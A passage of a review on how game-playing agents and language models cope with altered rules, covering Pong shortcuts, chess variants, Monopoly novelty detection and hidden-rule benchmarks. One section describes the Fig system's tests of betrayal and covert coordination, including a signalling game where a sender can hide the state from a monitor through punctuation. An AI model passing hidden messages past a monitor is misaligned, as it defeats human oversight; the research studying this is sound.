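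The problem was worst in Secret Mafia. In this six-player game, a secret minority tries to eliminate the other players, who try to identify its members through discussion and votes. The top-ranked agent in the small-model division made an error in 4 of its 130 games. At least one opponent made an error in 129 of the 130 games, and an opponent's error ended the game in 61. Games that were cut short lasted fewer than three turns on average, compared with 8 to 12 for a normal game. A high rank therefore reflects an agent's ability to avoid invalid moves more than its skill at deception or detection.

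Opponents made errors much less often in Colonel Blotto, where two players divide troops between battlefields. An opponent made an error in only 6 of the 446 games played by the top three agents in the same division.

The competition recorded no errors in its three-player Prisoner's Dilemma. The organisers attribute this partly to the simple choice between two moves and partly to the software, which replaced any invalid move with cooperation. This keeps games going, but it turns a faulty agent into an unintended Cooperator, and any opponent that defects against it gains from the fault.

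Rule changes are likely to make this problem worse, because agents used to the old game may keep trying moves that are no longer legal. If a change makes three opponents forfeit often, a careful but mediocre player will win more games than before and will appear robust if the test measures only win rates. The MindGames organisers suggest treating a ranking as a measure of surviving others' failures when more than about 30% of games contain an error and the median failed game ends before half the expected length. They also recommend reporting a player's own forfeits separately from its opponents'. Discarding every game with an error is not always possible, since that would leave the top Secret Mafia agent with one game out of 130.

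Another remedy is to choose reliable opponents in advance. The organisers froze a pool of highly ranked agents that made relatively few errors, and anyone can test a new agent against them. Such a pool would suit the conditions with old opponents. However, its agents achieved their rankings and low error counts under the original rules, so an experimenter would have to check their errors again under the new ones.

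### The same rules with different players

Opponents affect the result even when they make only legal moves. *RuleSmith* (2026) describes a system that changes the rules of a small strategy game until its two unequal sides, the Empire and the Nomads, win about equally often. Two language models play the game, and a search program adjusts 12 numbers, such as the damage of an attack or the cost of a new unit. Each side was played by either the 2-billion-parameter version of a model or the stronger 8-billion-parameter version, which made four pairings. The search produced one set of rules for each pairing, and the experiment then tested each set with all four pairings. The table shows the Empire's wins in 100 games.

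| Rules tuned for | Weak Empire, weak Nomads | Weak Empire, strong Nomads | Strong Empire, weak Nomads | Strong Empire, strong Nomads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak Empire, weak Nomads | 48 | 32 | 73 | 55 |
| Weak Empire, strong Nomads | 81 | 47 | 91 | 75 |
| Strong Empire, weak Nomads | 37 | 6 | 52 | 29 |
| Strong Empire, strong Nomads | 53 | 24 | 81 | 51 |

Each set of rules is close to even for the pairing it was tuned for, but often not for the others. Under the rules in the last row, the Empire wins anywhere from 24 to 81 of 100 games depending on who plays. The margin of error is about 10 wins either way, so this range is far wider than chance would explain. Replacing the first row's rules with the last row's seems to help the Empire in two pairings and hurt it in the other two, but none of those changes exceeds 8 wins, so they could be due to chance.

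The rules for two strong players did carry over to some other players. Wins were split evenly when a model from a different family played both sides, and the Empire won 32 of 60 games between human players, who had all co-written the study.

The games between humans and language models look balanced too, but only because the humans played each side equally often. In the games between humans and the weaker model, the Empire won 27 of 60 (45%), but it won 26 of 30 when a human played it and only 1 of 30 when the model did. An average over both seats is a fair test of whether the rules favour one side, but it is almost no help in predicting how a particular player will do in a particular match.

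Copies of the same player can also lower each other's performance. The stronger of the two main hand-written players in GNOME, the Monopoly simulator, makes elaborate trade offers to several opponents at once. Kejriwal and Thomas found that its average performance can fall when more than one copy plays, while a weaker player does better. They don't explain why, but copies that want the same properties and refuse the same trades could obstruct each other, as in the stand-off over Park Place and Boardwalk. The line-up should therefore stay the same before and after a rule change. If an experimenter adds a third die and also replaces a simple opponent with a second copy of the tested player, the two effects can't be separated.

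### When everyone can gain or lose

In a zero-sum game, a rule change can only move points from one player to another. In other games, it can make everyone better or worse off. A relative score, like the one in the Prisoner's Dilemma study, does not show this, so the experimenter should report every player's payoff and their total.

Silva's other example, an altered version of matching pennies, shows how much of the benefit of a rule change can depend on the opponent. Two players each choose heads or tails. In the baseline, the "matcher" gains 1 point if the choices agree and loses 1 if they differ, and the opponent's payoffs are the reverse. Both should choose at random with equal probability. In the altered game, the matcher gains 7 points instead of 1 when both choose heads, while the opponent still loses only 1, so the game is no longer zero-sum.

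In the new equilibrium, the matcher still chooses heads half the time, although one might expect it to do so more often. The opponent's payoffs haven't changed, but it now chooses heads one fifth of the time instead of half. If the opponent still chose heads half the time, the matcher would do best to choose heads every time, and the opponent could then win every round with tails. When the opponent chooses heads one fifth of the time, the matcher earns the same on average from heads and tails, so it has no reason to favour either.

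| Condition | Matcher, choosing heads half the time | Opponent |
|---|---|---|
| Old rules, old opponent | 0 | 0 |
| New rules, old opponent | 1.5 | 0 |
| New rules, equilibrium opponent | 0.6 | 0 |

Against the old opponent, the matcher would do best by always choosing heads, earning 3 points per round, twice what its old strategy earns. Against the equilibrium opponent, the matcher can earn at most 0.6 points per round, and its old strategy earns that much, so it has no regret. A test with old opponents would therefore overstate the matcher's gain from the new rule and make its strategy look badly outdated. Adaptation lowers the two players' combined score from 1.5 points per round to 0.6 in this game.

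Choosing an adapted opponent also takes more care when the game isn't zero-sum. An opponent trained only to reduce the tested player's payoff may sabotage the game, so it is more realistic to use one trained to maximise its own payoff under the new rules.

### Changing incentives to bring out a behaviour

Experimenters can also alter a game to study what players do rather than how well they score. *Fig* (Gu, Wang and Ouporov, 2026) presents a system that starts from a description of a behaviour, such as betrayal or covert coordination. It picks suitable games from a catalogue of 135 text games or has a language model write new ones. It then changes the rules and incentives, the opponents, or the information and instructions that the tested player receives. Automatic checks and a language-model judge decide whether the player attempted the behaviour.

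One covert-coordination test modifies a signalling game. A sender sees a hidden state, either 0 or 1, and sends a message to a receiver. Both earn a point if the receiver chooses the matching number. Fig adds an instruction not to reveal the state and a monitor that penalises the sender for messages that depend on it. The receiver is a program that treats "Received." as 0 and "Received!" as 1, so the sender can pass on the state through punctuation, which the monitor may not detect.

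Gu and colleagues ran five language models three times each on 204 such scenarios. Averaged over six behaviours, the models attempted the target behaviour in 45.2% of the games that could be judged. The rate for covert coordination was 13.3%. These rates alone don't show that the changes caused the behaviour, since the models might have done the same in the original game. In the 60 scenarios where the altered game could be compared with a matched control, the changes raised attempts by 10.9 percentage points on average (95% interval 4.2 to 18.1).

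Attempts at covert coordination, however, fell by 0.2 points (interval −4.3 to 3.8). There is no sign that the altered incentives made models coordinate secretly, though this comparison used only seven controls. Some scenarios included instructions against secret action so that any coordination would count as covert, and Gu and colleagues suggest that these instructions may have discouraged it.

Even where attempts at exploitation rose, the rule change may not be the cause. Of the 177 scenarios based on catalogue games, 168 combined more than one type of change. In one sealed-bid auction, for example, players had 100 coins to bid on three items. The original game rejected bids of 70, 70 and 0 because they add up to 140, while the altered game checked each bid separately and accepted them. Attempts at exploitation rose from 2 in 15 games to 13 in 15. But in the altered game, the player also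 learned of the new check from the briefing and faced a scripted opponent. A player who bids 140 coins after learning that the game allows it may just be playing well under the new rules. Changing the rule, the briefing and the opponent one at a time would show how much each contributed.

Scripted opponents may look artificial. Human reviewers judged fully scripted opponents realistic in only 13 of 30 games, but in 29 of 30 when a script controlled only the key moves and a language model handled the rest. The script and the model could still contradict each other. In one trading game, the language model said that cooperation was over, but the script later made the promised concession.

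The reviewers also warned that a player who misreads the rules can appear to show the behaviour under test. In a generated game called "Lantern Berths", a model repeatedly mistook the number of players in a berth for information about payoffs. It concluded that an ally had betrayed it, when in fact another player had entered the same berth. This mistake led it to try to recruit partners for covert coordination later. Conversely, a model that doesn't understand an opportunity can't take it, and its restraint may look like a preference for honest play. To separate these cases, testers could give each player a few sample outcomes before the match and ask it to work out who earns what.

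## Do trained policies carry over to altered rules?

Trained policies often don't carry over to altered rules, even when the change makes the game easier. Training rewards any behaviour that earns points, regardless of why it works. If two things always occur together under the old rules, an agent can respond to either one and score equally well. A rule change that separates them shows which one the agent was using.

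### The Pong shortcut

Pong is a table-tennis video game in which two players move paddles up and down to return a ball, and the first to 21 points wins. An agent's score is its own points minus its opponent's. In the Atari version that researchers use, the opponent is a fixed program that moves its paddle up or down toward the ball's height. The paddle therefore stays roughly level with the ball, and an agent can judge the ball's height from it.

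*HackAtari* (Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues, 2024) altered Pong so that the opponent stands still from the moment it returns the ball until the agent hits it back. The ball moves as before, so an agent that watches it should do at least as well as in the ordinary game. Agents trained on ordinary Pong with PPO, a common reinforcement-learning algorithm, averaged 16.0 in that game and −12.6 against the "lazy" opponent. PPO agents trained against the lazy opponent scored 18.1, so the altered game was not too hard to learn.

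Inspecting the network would probably not have exposed the problem. Importance maps, which highlight the parts of the screen that most influence a network's choices, pick out the ball and both paddles. This is consistent with sound play, but the maps don't show how the network uses each object. Delfosse and colleagues class the failure as goal misgeneralisation, like the CoinRun agent's, although the Pong agent may have the right goal and use the wrong cue to reach it.

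The lazy opponent counts here as a change of opponent, because a player could also stand still in ordinary Pong. Researchers usually treat it as a change to the game because the opponent is part of the Atari program. An agent can learn to rely on its opponents' behavior in any game with several players, because opponents react to things that the agent also needs to know. For instance, a poker agent trained against players who bet only on strong hands could learn to treat every bet as a sign of strength.

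### Why make the games easier?

The source code of the Atari games is not public, so HackAtari alters them by overwriting values in the console's memory during play. This requires knowing which values the game uses. For example, Pong stores the opponent's position in two places, but only one of them can be changed to move the paddle, because the game immediately overwrites any change to the other.

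*Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025) expanded the collection from 50 variations to more than 224, covering over 33 games. Most of the variations simplify the game. For example, one stops the cars in Freeway, where a chicken crosses a busy road, and another stops the drifting blocks of ice that the player jumps between in Frostbite.

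If an experimenter speeds up the ball in Pong and an agent's score falls, the agent may have relied on a shortcut, or the game may just have become harder. Blüml and colleagues chose simplifications to try to rule out the second explanation. They count a change as a simplification if people score at least as well after it as before.

Some variations change only the colours on the screen. These are controls, since the best way to play stays the same, yet they caused some of the largest drops in score. In Boxing, turning the PPO agent's boxer red cut the agent's score from 99 to −1.

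### Agents and people on 15 games

Blüml and colleagues tested agents from six learning algorithms, each trained on the original games for 200 million frames. For 15 games, they also recruited people online to play the original and one variation. Each person practised one game for 10 to 15 minutes, then played the original followed by the variation, for 15 minutes each.

The study measures each player's performance change:

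performance change = [(*M*new − *R*new) − (*M*old − *R*old)] / |*M*old − *R*old|

*M* is the player's score and *R* is the score of a player who acts at random, each in the new or the old version of the game. A result of −100% means the player now does no better than random, and +100% means its lead over the random player has doubled.

People improved on 13 of the 15 games. IMPALA, the algorithm whose agents held up best, lost more than half its performance on 10 of them, and the other algorithms generally did worse. People did slightly worse in Bank Heist, where the variation added police cars that constantly chase the player but also raised the reward for robbing a bank. They did clearly worse in Ms. Pac-Man, where the maze changed, though they still lost less than any of the agents.

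The Pong scores illustrate the measure. The human scores come from the 2024 study. The percentages are based on an assumed random-player score of −20 in both versions, close to the −20.1 that Delfosse and colleagues measured against the lazy opponent.

| Player | Ordinary Pong | Lazy opponent | Performance change |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN agent | 19 | −15 | −87% |
| PPO agent | 18 | −15 | −87% |
| IMPALA agent | 9 | 6 | −10% |
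| People | −13.7 | −12.2 | +24% |

People gained only 1.5 points, but this counts as 24% because they started just 6.3 points above a random player. Their scores varied by several points, so the gain could be due to chance. After the change, the PPO and DQN agents played about as badly as the people, while IMPALA still played far better. The measure therefore compares how stable the players are, not how well they play.

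IMPALA's result also shows that the Pong shortcut is not inevitable. Blüml and colleagues suggest that network design affects robustness more than the choice of learning algorithm does. Their evidence is unclear, because the main text describes a simpler network for PPO than for IMPALA, while the appendix describes an IMPALA-style network for PPO. If the appendix is right, network design is unlikely to explain why only the PPO agent failed.

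Agents sometimes scored higher when a game was simplified in a way they had not seen in training. In the shooting game StarGunner, IMPALA's score rose from about 167,000 to 878,000 when the flying enemies stood still.

### When an easier game is harder to learn

In Kangaroo, a mother kangaroo climbs to rescue her joey while monkeys attack her. The player earns points for punching monkeys, collecting fruit and reaching the joey. Blüml and colleagues report that agents prioritize fighting over the rescue. When the researchers removed the monkeys and the falling coconuts, the PPO agent's score fell from 13,525 to 0 and the IMPALA agent's fell from 6,244 to 0. In the earlier study by Delfosse and colleagues, human players' scores rose from 2,344 to 12,200 after the same change.

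PPO agents that Delfosse and colleagues trained without the dangers also scored 0, so the earlier agents' zeros don't prove that they had learned a bad habit. The agents trained without the dangers had only 10 million frames of training and apparently never reached a reward to learn from. Punching monkeys provides frequent points near the start, whereas reaching the joey takes a long climb. Removing the monkeys therefore makes the game harder for a program that has to discover the aim by chance, even though it makes the game easier for a person who understands the aim.

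Retraining agents under the altered rules helps show why the original agents failed. New agents learned to beat the lazy Pong opponent, so the old agents failed because of what they had learned in ordinary Pong. In Kangaroo, the old agents' habits and the scarcity of rewards could both be responsible.

### Would it help to show agents objects instead of pixels?

Most Atari agents receive the screen as a grid of pixels. Object-centred agents receive a simplified description of the objects in view, such as their positions and sizes. Colour changes barely affect these agents. In the Boxing test where the PPO agent did badly, an agent that saw only the outlines of the objects scored 96 before and after the change.

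Gameplay changes still caused large drops in performance. SCoBots, which choose their moves with decision trees, were the most robust of these agents and lost less than 30% on 9 of the 15 games. A list of objects removes irrelevant detail but includes the opponent's paddle, so an agent can learn the same shortcut in Pong. Blüml and colleagues trained some of the object-centred agents for only 40 million frames, so comparisons with the pixel-based agents partly reflect different amounts of training.

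### How fair was the comparison with people?

The test favored people, who had 15 minutes to get used to each variation, while the agents could not learn after training. People also always played the original first, so some of their improvement may have come from practice. A second group that played the original twice would have shown how much. The study gives the number of participants as 128 in one place and 134 in another, with at least eight people per game.

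The games limit what the results can show about strategy. Most have one player, and the opponents in Pong and Boxing are programs that never adapt. Blüml and colleagues also note that the variations have no common scale of difficulty, so a 50% drop in one game is hard to compare with the same drop in another.

### A chess network in unfamiliar variants

Chess allows a stricter test, with two players and many established variants. Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, trained a network to copy the moves that the chess engine Stockfish chose in more than 500 million positions. The network picks a move from the current position without looking ahead. With no further training, it then played two variants:

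- Chess960 shuffles the pieces on each player's back row. This is mainly a change of starting position.
- Horde gives White 36 pawns and no king. Black wins by capturing all of them, while White still has to checkmate Black. This changes how the game ends, so it is a rule mutation.

The network played a tournament in each game against five weakened versions of Stockfish, or of a related engine in Horde.

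| Game | Legal moves | Place in tournament | Better than this share of Lichess players |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard chess | 99.92% | 3rd of 6 | 48.5% |
| Chess960 | 99.36% | 5th of 6 | 42.9% |
| Horde | 95.96% | 6th of 6 | 8.4% |

The network learned how the pieces move much more reliably than how to use them well. In artificial positions with up to 15 knights, it made a legal move 90% of the time but matched Stockfish's first choice only 2% of the time. Even a 96% legality rate is low over a whole game, because about one move in 25 is illegal. Some of the poor results in Horde may come from illegal moves rather than bad strategy.

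In Chess960, the network's performance dropped more against Stockfish than against the people and programs on Lichess, an online chess server. Mészáros and colleagues suggest that this is because Stockfish searches the same way from any starting position, while people rely on memorised openings that no longer apply. If so, a player can keep its rank after a rule change because its opponents get worse by as much as it does. A full-strength Stockfish played the first ten moves of each Chess960 game in the tournament, so the network's decline there involved more than openings.

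Mészáros and colleagues also report that the network did better as Black in Horde, with 76 wins in 250 games compared with 31 as White. But their table implies only 45 wins as Black, and 76 is the total for both colours. The difference between 45 and 31 is small enough to be chance, so it is weak evidence that the network adapted to Black's new objective of capturing all of White's pieces. Capturing pieces is also usually a good idea in ordinary chess.

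### Learning the new rules from scratch

AlphaZero, a program that learns by playing against itself, can show what good play looks like once a player has had time to learn the new rules. For *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero* (2020), Tomašev, Paquet and colleagues trained it from scratch on each of nine chess variants. One variant, Torpedo, lets pawns advance two squares from anywhere on the board, and another lets them move sideways.

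The trained players made heavy use of the new moves. A two-square advance that ordinary chess forbids occurred in 94% of Torpedo games, and a sideways pawn move occurred in 99.6% of games in the variant that allows it. The strength of some openings also changed. The Chigorin Defence, an opening for Black that is slightly inferior in ordinary chess, seems to lose when pawns can move sideways. White won every time in a small sample of slower games.

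These results suggest what a policy trained on ordinary chess would miss in the variants, but they don't show how much worse it would play, because no such network was tested on them. An experimenter could measure this by having the old network play Torpedo against the Torpedo network. The old network might avoid the new pawn moves and still win, or it might lose quickly because it fails to defend against them.

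The variant without castling would be an easier test than Torpedo, which requires moves that never occurred in training. Ordinary chess already includes positions in which neither player may castle, for example because both kings have moved. A network trained on ordinary chess would already have trained on such positions, though rarely with all the pieces on their starting squares.

### When a strength becomes a weakness

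A player facing new rules can also keep some of its old knowledge and continue learning, rather than play unchanged or start from scratch. *EngineLab* (Gu and Yuan, 2026) studied this in seven chess variants. According to the documentation in tianyi-gu's *EngineLab* repository, the players look a few moves ahead using the current variant's rules, then score the resulting positions on features such as material (the value of the pieces on the board) and king safety. Different players use different combinations of features. Every player knows the new rules, so the test isolates knowledge of what makes a position good.

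Gu and Yuan measure each feature's importance with the Banzhaf power index, which comes from the study of voting:

importance of a feature = average of [score with the feature − score without it]

The average covers all 1,024 combinations of the other ten features. A positive value means that attending to the feature helps, and a negative value means it hurts.

Six of the 11 features changed sign between variants, and the most important feature differed in five of the seven variants. Antichess shows how a sign can change. Captures are compulsory and a player wins by losing all its pieces, so trying to keep material makes winning harder. Looking further ahead would not necessarily help a player that does this, because it would only get better at reaching positions where it keeps its material.

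Gu and Yuan also tested whether learning one variant helps with another. Their learner repeatedly tries different strategies and gradually favours those that win. With a "warm start", it begins with the preferences it learned in another variant. Gu and Yuan tested warm starts on all 42 ordered pairs of the seven variants, five times each. Warm starts helped between similar variants but reliably hurt when the first variant had an inverted objective. In that case, the learner has to overcome its old preferences before it can form better ones, so it would do better with no experience.

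EngineLab's players are deliberately simple. They give equal weight to every feature they use, and the code ranks them only against one another. A feature that hurts a player in these tournaments might help a stronger one that can weight it correctly.

### Searching with a simulator of the new rules

A player that searches for its moves can receive the new rules directly, as an updated simulator. An early study, Pérez-Liébana, Samothrakis and colleagues' *Analyzing the Robustness of General Video Game Playing Agents*, shows how much this helps. It tested six such players, including the winners of the 2014 and 2015 General Video Game AI competitions, on four single-player games. In one change, the game replaced a quarter of the player's chosen actions with random ones. The simulator reproduced this noise in one condition, and in another it still carried out every action as chosen.

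| Program | Wins in the ordinary game | Wins with noise, accurate simulator | Wins with noise, outdated simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLETS, the 2014 winner | 89.0% | 49.8% | 40.3% |
| Basic Monte Carlo tree search | 82.5% | 74.8% | 68.5% |
| Average of all six | 82.2% | 55.3% | 46.9% |

Updating the simulator raised the average win rate by about 8 percentage points, but the rate was still 27 points lower than in the ordinary game. Some of that loss is unavoidable, since even a perfect player wins less often if a quarter of its actions go wrong. But the basic search program lost only 8 points with the accurate simulator, so the other programs could probably have done much better. OLETS fell from first to last in the overall ranking. The more elaborate programs may have depended on assumptions that suited the ordinary games.

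Programs like AlphaZero combine a simulator with a trained network, and updating the simulator leaves the network out of date. Tamassia and Böhmer (2025), in *Improving Robustness of AlphaZero Algorithms to Test-Time Environment Changes*, explain why search can be slow to correct it. The search chooses which action *a* to explore next by the highest value of

*Q*(*a*) + *C* × *P*(*a*) × √*N* / (1 + *N*(*a*))

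*Q*(*a*) is the average value found so far after taking action *a*, and *P*(*a*) is the probability the network gives to *a*. *N* is the number of visits to the current position, and *N*(*a*) is the number of those visits that chose *a*. *C* sets how strongly the search favours little-explored actions. The network affects both parts of the formula because it supplies *P* and estimates the value of each new position that goes into *Q*.

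Suppose a door that was open in training is now closed. The simulator correctly shows that walking into it leaves the agent where it was, but the network still gives that spot a high value because it used to lead to the goal. Bumping into the door carries no penalty, so the estimate falls only because the method discounts delayed rewards. If each step reduces a reward's value by 5%, it takes 14 bumps in a row to halve the estimate. Simulating these bumps leaves the search less time to explore other routes.

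Tamassia and Böhmer tested three remedies in small mazes whose openings had moved. They set *C* to zero so the search would follow its current best route further, kept useful parts of the previous search after each move, and blocked routes that returned to a place already visited. Each remedy helped modestly on its own, but together they produced nearly optimal play even with little search time.

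In a game with more than one player, an outdated network causes a further problem because the search also uses it to predict opponents' moves. A program with a perfect simulator of Torpedo chess but an old network might barely examine an opponent's new pawn moves until it is too late to stop them. Varied training may help. Tamassia and Böhmer cite a study by Min and Motani of Brick Tic-Tac-Toe, a two-player extension of noughts and crosses, in which AlphaZero handled new configurations better after training on a variety of configurations.

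## Can players notice and adapt to a change nobody announces?

Updating a player's simulator helps under new rules, but somebody first has to know what changed. If nobody announces the change, the player must notice it, work out which rule changed, and revise its strategy.

Thai and colleagues give an example from Monopoly. A player with $500 pays the fine to leave jail, which is normally $50, so their program predicts that the player will have $450 left. It observes $477 instead, so something has changed. The program then treats the fine as unknown, tries every value from $1 to $500, and discards those that contradict the observation. Only a fine of $23 fits, so the program puts that figure into its model of the game and plans with it from then on.

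One observation is enough here only because the program assumes that the fine is a fixed amount. A fine of 4.6% of the player's cash would also come to $23. To tell the two rules apart, the program would have to observe a payment by someone with a different amount of cash. A player that knows the new fine must still decide when to pay it, because leaving jail early in the game gives it a chance to buy property, while staying there late in the game avoids rent.

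### How many rolls reveal a loaded die?

A wrong cash total proves that a rule has changed, but no sequence of rolls can prove that a die is loaded, because a fair die can produce any sequence. A player that reacts to weak evidence will raise false alarms, while one that waits for strong evidence will use the old odds for longer. Suppose a player declares a die loaded after a certain number of sixes in a row. The table shows how many rolls that takes on average.

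| Sixes in a row required | Fair die (a false alarm) | Die that shows six a third of the time | Die that shows six half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 42 | 12 | 6 |
| 3 | 258 | 39 | 14 |
| 4 | 1,554 | 120 | 30 |
| 5 | 9,330 | 363 | 62 |

Requiring one more six makes false alarms about six times rarer. It also roughly doubles the delay for the heavily loaded die and triples it for the other.

Waiting for a run of sixes ignores useful evidence, because any other number resets the count. A better method uses every roll. A six is three times as likely with the heavily loaded die as with a fair one, and any other result is 0.6 times as likely. Suppose the player multiplies these factors together and concludes that the die is loaded when the product reaches 100. With a fair die, the chance of ever reaching 100 is at most 1%. With the loaded die, it takes fewer than 20 rolls on average. But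 the player must guess in advance what kind of loading to look for.

SAIL-ON's scoring discouraged hasty alarms. A trial counted as a correct detection only if the player had raised no alarm before the change, so one false alarm could spoil a trial of 100 games.

### A player that stores the rules as a graph

The player in *Detecting and Adapting to Novelty in Games* stores facts about the board in a knowledge graph, a network of links such as the one between a property and its price. A second graph holds the rules as if-then statements. For example, if a player on Baltic Avenue throws a 5, that player moves to Vermont Avenue. The design handles a rule change in four steps:

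1. The player learns the graphs from games under the ordinary rules.
2. After every step of a later game, it checks for links that have appeared or disappeared. For dice, it tracks how often each result occurs until it is confident that the odds have shifted.
3. If the rule graph predicts the next state badly, the program tries small edits, such as adding a condition to a rule, removing one, or adding a new rule. It keeps the edits that improve the predictions.
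4. The neural network that chooses the moves starts learning again. Between turns, it can practise in imaginary games that follow the revised rules.

The player detected 73.8% of the evaluators' hidden changes, each in a single step, and raised no false alarms. Its win rate did not always fall after the changes it missed, so some of them may not have required a different strategy.

A separate experiment measured the player's recovery after the researchers raised the price of some properties to $1,499 or cut their rent to zero. Its win rate against a hand-written opponent fell from about 48% to 25%, then returned to about 50% with retraining. An ordinary network without the graph recovered to the same level but took longer.

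These experiments tested the parts of the system separately. The researchers retrained the network themselves, so its recovery did not depend on detecting the change. They had not yet used the imaginary games for retraining, and tested only how well the rule graph predicted the next state after learning from up to 200 turns of one game. The graph did much better than random guesses but still made errors.

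### Players that revise a model instead of retraining

The earlier Monopoly player by Gopalakrishnan and colleagues needs no retraining, since its valuations use the rules as it currently understands them. It looks one move ahead and picks the move that leads to the position with the highest value, as long as it keeps enough cash to avoid bankruptcy:

value = property owned + expected rent balance over five turns + expected rent balance over five laps + potential of the best colour group

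The player halves a colour group's potential for each property it still lacks. If an experimenter enlarges a group from two properties to four, a player who owns one lacks three instead of one, so the multiplier falls from a half to an eighth.

For dice, the player combines its starting odds with the rolls it has seen. The starting odds act like a number of imaginary fair rolls. If there are 60 of these, ten for each face, and the player then sees 15 sixes in 30 real rolls, it estimates the chance of a six at 25 in 90, or 28%. With only six imaginary rolls, the estimate would be 44%, but a short run of sixes from a fair die would mislead the player more easily.

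Independent evaluators compared this player with players from other SAIL-ON teams. Before any change, it won 76% of its games and the next best team's player won 64%. Each cell below gives the results for easy, medium and hard changes, in that order.

| Type of change | Changes detected | Games won | Games won by the best rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| New values, such as rents | 90%, 90%, 75% | 70%, 94%, 62% | 62%, 69%, 46% |
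| New kinds of property or action | 40%, 47%, 48% | 71%, 65%, 29% | 58%, 62%, 43% |
| New layout or colour groups | 52%, 32%, 32% | 75%, 78%, 82% | 58%, 51%, 68% |

The player was best at detecting new values, many of which it could read directly from the game state. It did worst after hard changes that introduced new kinds of property or action, probably because the formula had no term for them. A rival won more games in that category, even though no rival detected more than 24% of the changes. The player won 94% of its games after medium changes in values, a higher rate than before any change, perhaps because some of these changes hurt its opponents more than it.

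The later player by Thai and colleagues uses the revised rules to simulate several moves ahead, then estimates the value of the resulting position. The simulations are short, which limits the damage if the player has misunderstood a change. In the independent evaluation, the player raised no false alarms and detected every change except the 20% of hard relation changes mentioned earlier. The evaluation tested changes to actions, interactions and relations, so the figures are not directly comparable with the earlier player's. The logic program that solves the jail-fine puzzle was too slow for the evaluation, so the team replaced it with ordinary Python code.

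Thai and colleagues also ran their player without the components that detect and handle changes, which shows how much adaptation contributed.

| Type of change | Games won with adaptation | Games won without it |
|---|---|---|
| Actions | 83% | 76% |
| Relations | 82% | 68% |
| Interactions | 90% | 73% |

Adaptation helped in every category, but the player won most of its games even without adapting. A high win rate after a hidden change is therefore poor evidence of adaptation unless the experimenter also tests a version of the player that cannot adapt.

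### Learning a way past a failed step

A planner can correct a fine by trying different numbers, but this doesn't help if the new rule requires a sequence of actions it has never considered. *RAPid-Learn* (Goel, Shukla and colleagues, 2022) combines planning with reinforcement learning to handle such cases. Its agent plays alone in a grid world modelled on the video game Minecraft. It plans to make a pogo stick, which requires rubber. In the ordinary game, it can extract rubber from any tree. After the change, it must find a new kind of tree and place a tap beside it before it can extract rubber.

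The agent follows its old plan until a step doesn't have the expected effect. It then treats that step alone as a small learning problem. It explores, favouring new objects and actions, and earns a reward for reaching a state from which the plan can continue. It stores the successful behaviour for the next time the step fails.

This approach limits the learning to the broken part of the plan. But only a failure triggers the learning, so the agent would miss a change that opened up a better plan while the old one still worked. In Monopoly, a player might never notice a new opportunity to borrow money if all its usual moves still worked.

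### Language models in games with hidden rules

Newer tests give language models games whose rules they must discover. Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026) designed 20 text games with unfamiliar or counterintuitive rules for *Learn2Play Bench*. In one, stealing a colleague's lunch leads to promotion and hard work does not. The models see the goal, the available actions and the results of each action, but not the rules. They play each game five times, or ten if it is hard, and can learn from earlier attempts without having their weights updated.

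The rules are hidden from the start and do not change during play, so the tests measure how well a model works out and uses rules that contradict its expectations, but not whether it notices a change in a familiar game.

The table shows some of the results, on a scale where 100 is the best known or estimated score. OpenCode and Claude Code are programs that let a model take actions, keep files and run calculations.

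| Player | Best attempt | Average of all attempts | Gain from early to late attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 with Claude Code | 81.8 | 62.3 | +27.1 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 with OpenCode | 80.1 | 61.0 | +23.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra with OpenCode | 76.2 | 56.1 | +23.8 |
| GPT-5 Mini with OpenCode | 34.0 | 22.3 | +9.2 |
| Best person in each game | 84.3 | 53.5 | +21.6 |
| Average person | 43.6 | 31.2 | +10.4 |

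Li and colleagues emphasise that the best people reached higher peak scores than any model. But they picked the best of 21 to 30 people for each game after seeing the scores, while each model's figure is an average over three trials. The average person did worse than ten of the eleven models tested with OpenCode.

The gains depend on experience from earlier attempts. Claude Opus 5 gained 11.4 points when its prompt included full records of those attempts, and lost 5.1 points when it started each attempt with no memory of the others.

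In one run of GemForge, a game in which players combine ingredients to make valuable gems, the model detected an obstacle but drew too broad a rule from it. The run used EvoTest, a method that rewrites the model's instructions after each attempt. EvoTest recorded that one combination of two gems had failed, and later added an instruction never to try any combination of that kind, including some that would have worked. The score rose from 46 to 83 and then stayed there.

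In another game, Haunted Inn, the problem was strategy. Claude Opus 5 correctly described which guests could not stay in certain rooms or next to each other. But it filled the rooms one guest at a time and left the last guest with nowhere safe to stay. On the next attempt, it reserved rooms for the guests with the fewest options.

Half the games change the visible situation between attempts while keeping the rules. In Poisoner, for example, a king's tastes stay the same but the menu changes. One GPT-5 Mini run kept serving the first dish on the menu, although the king accepted some dishes in that position and rejected others. Kimi K3 compared the accepted dishes to work out which tastes mattered. Most models learned more slowly when the situation changed than when it repeated. Claude Sonnet 5 improved by 2.2 points per attempt instead of 4.9, and Claude Opus 5 by 3.5 instead of 4.1.

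The software around a model also affects how well it learns. GPT-5.6 Sol's best attempts averaged 57.0 with OpenCode and 74.3 with Codex, OpenAI's own program. According to the blogger Simon Willison, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3, a test with unfamiliar visual environments, when it used the test's default software and 99.9% when it used OpenAI's, which preserves the model's reasoning between requests. DiG-bench, which Clark (2026) describes in *Import AI 469*, hides even more from players, who must discover both the rules and the objective in each of its 70 games.

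### Altered laws of nature

*SCIGAME* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) tests whether familiar knowledge makes a new rule harder to discover. It simulates 20 famous scientific laws and 24 relations from papers published between April and September 2026. Each also has a "counterfactual" version with an altered formula. In the harder version of the task, a model receives no candidate formulas and must infer the law from experiments. It either sees the results of four preset experiments or chooses its own experiments one at a time.

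The table shows how often GPT-6 Astra's answer gave accurate predictions for unseen inputs, and how often it also matched the exact formula.

| Law | Accurate, preset experiments | Exact, preset experiments | Accurate, own experiments | Exact, own experiments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Famous, real | 100% | 66.7% | 100% | 63.3% |
| Famous, altered | 20.0% | 0% | 95.0% | 1.7% |
| Recent, real | 90.3% | 20.8% | 100% | 19.4% |
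| Recent, altered | 41.7% | 9.7% | 98.6% | 16.7% |

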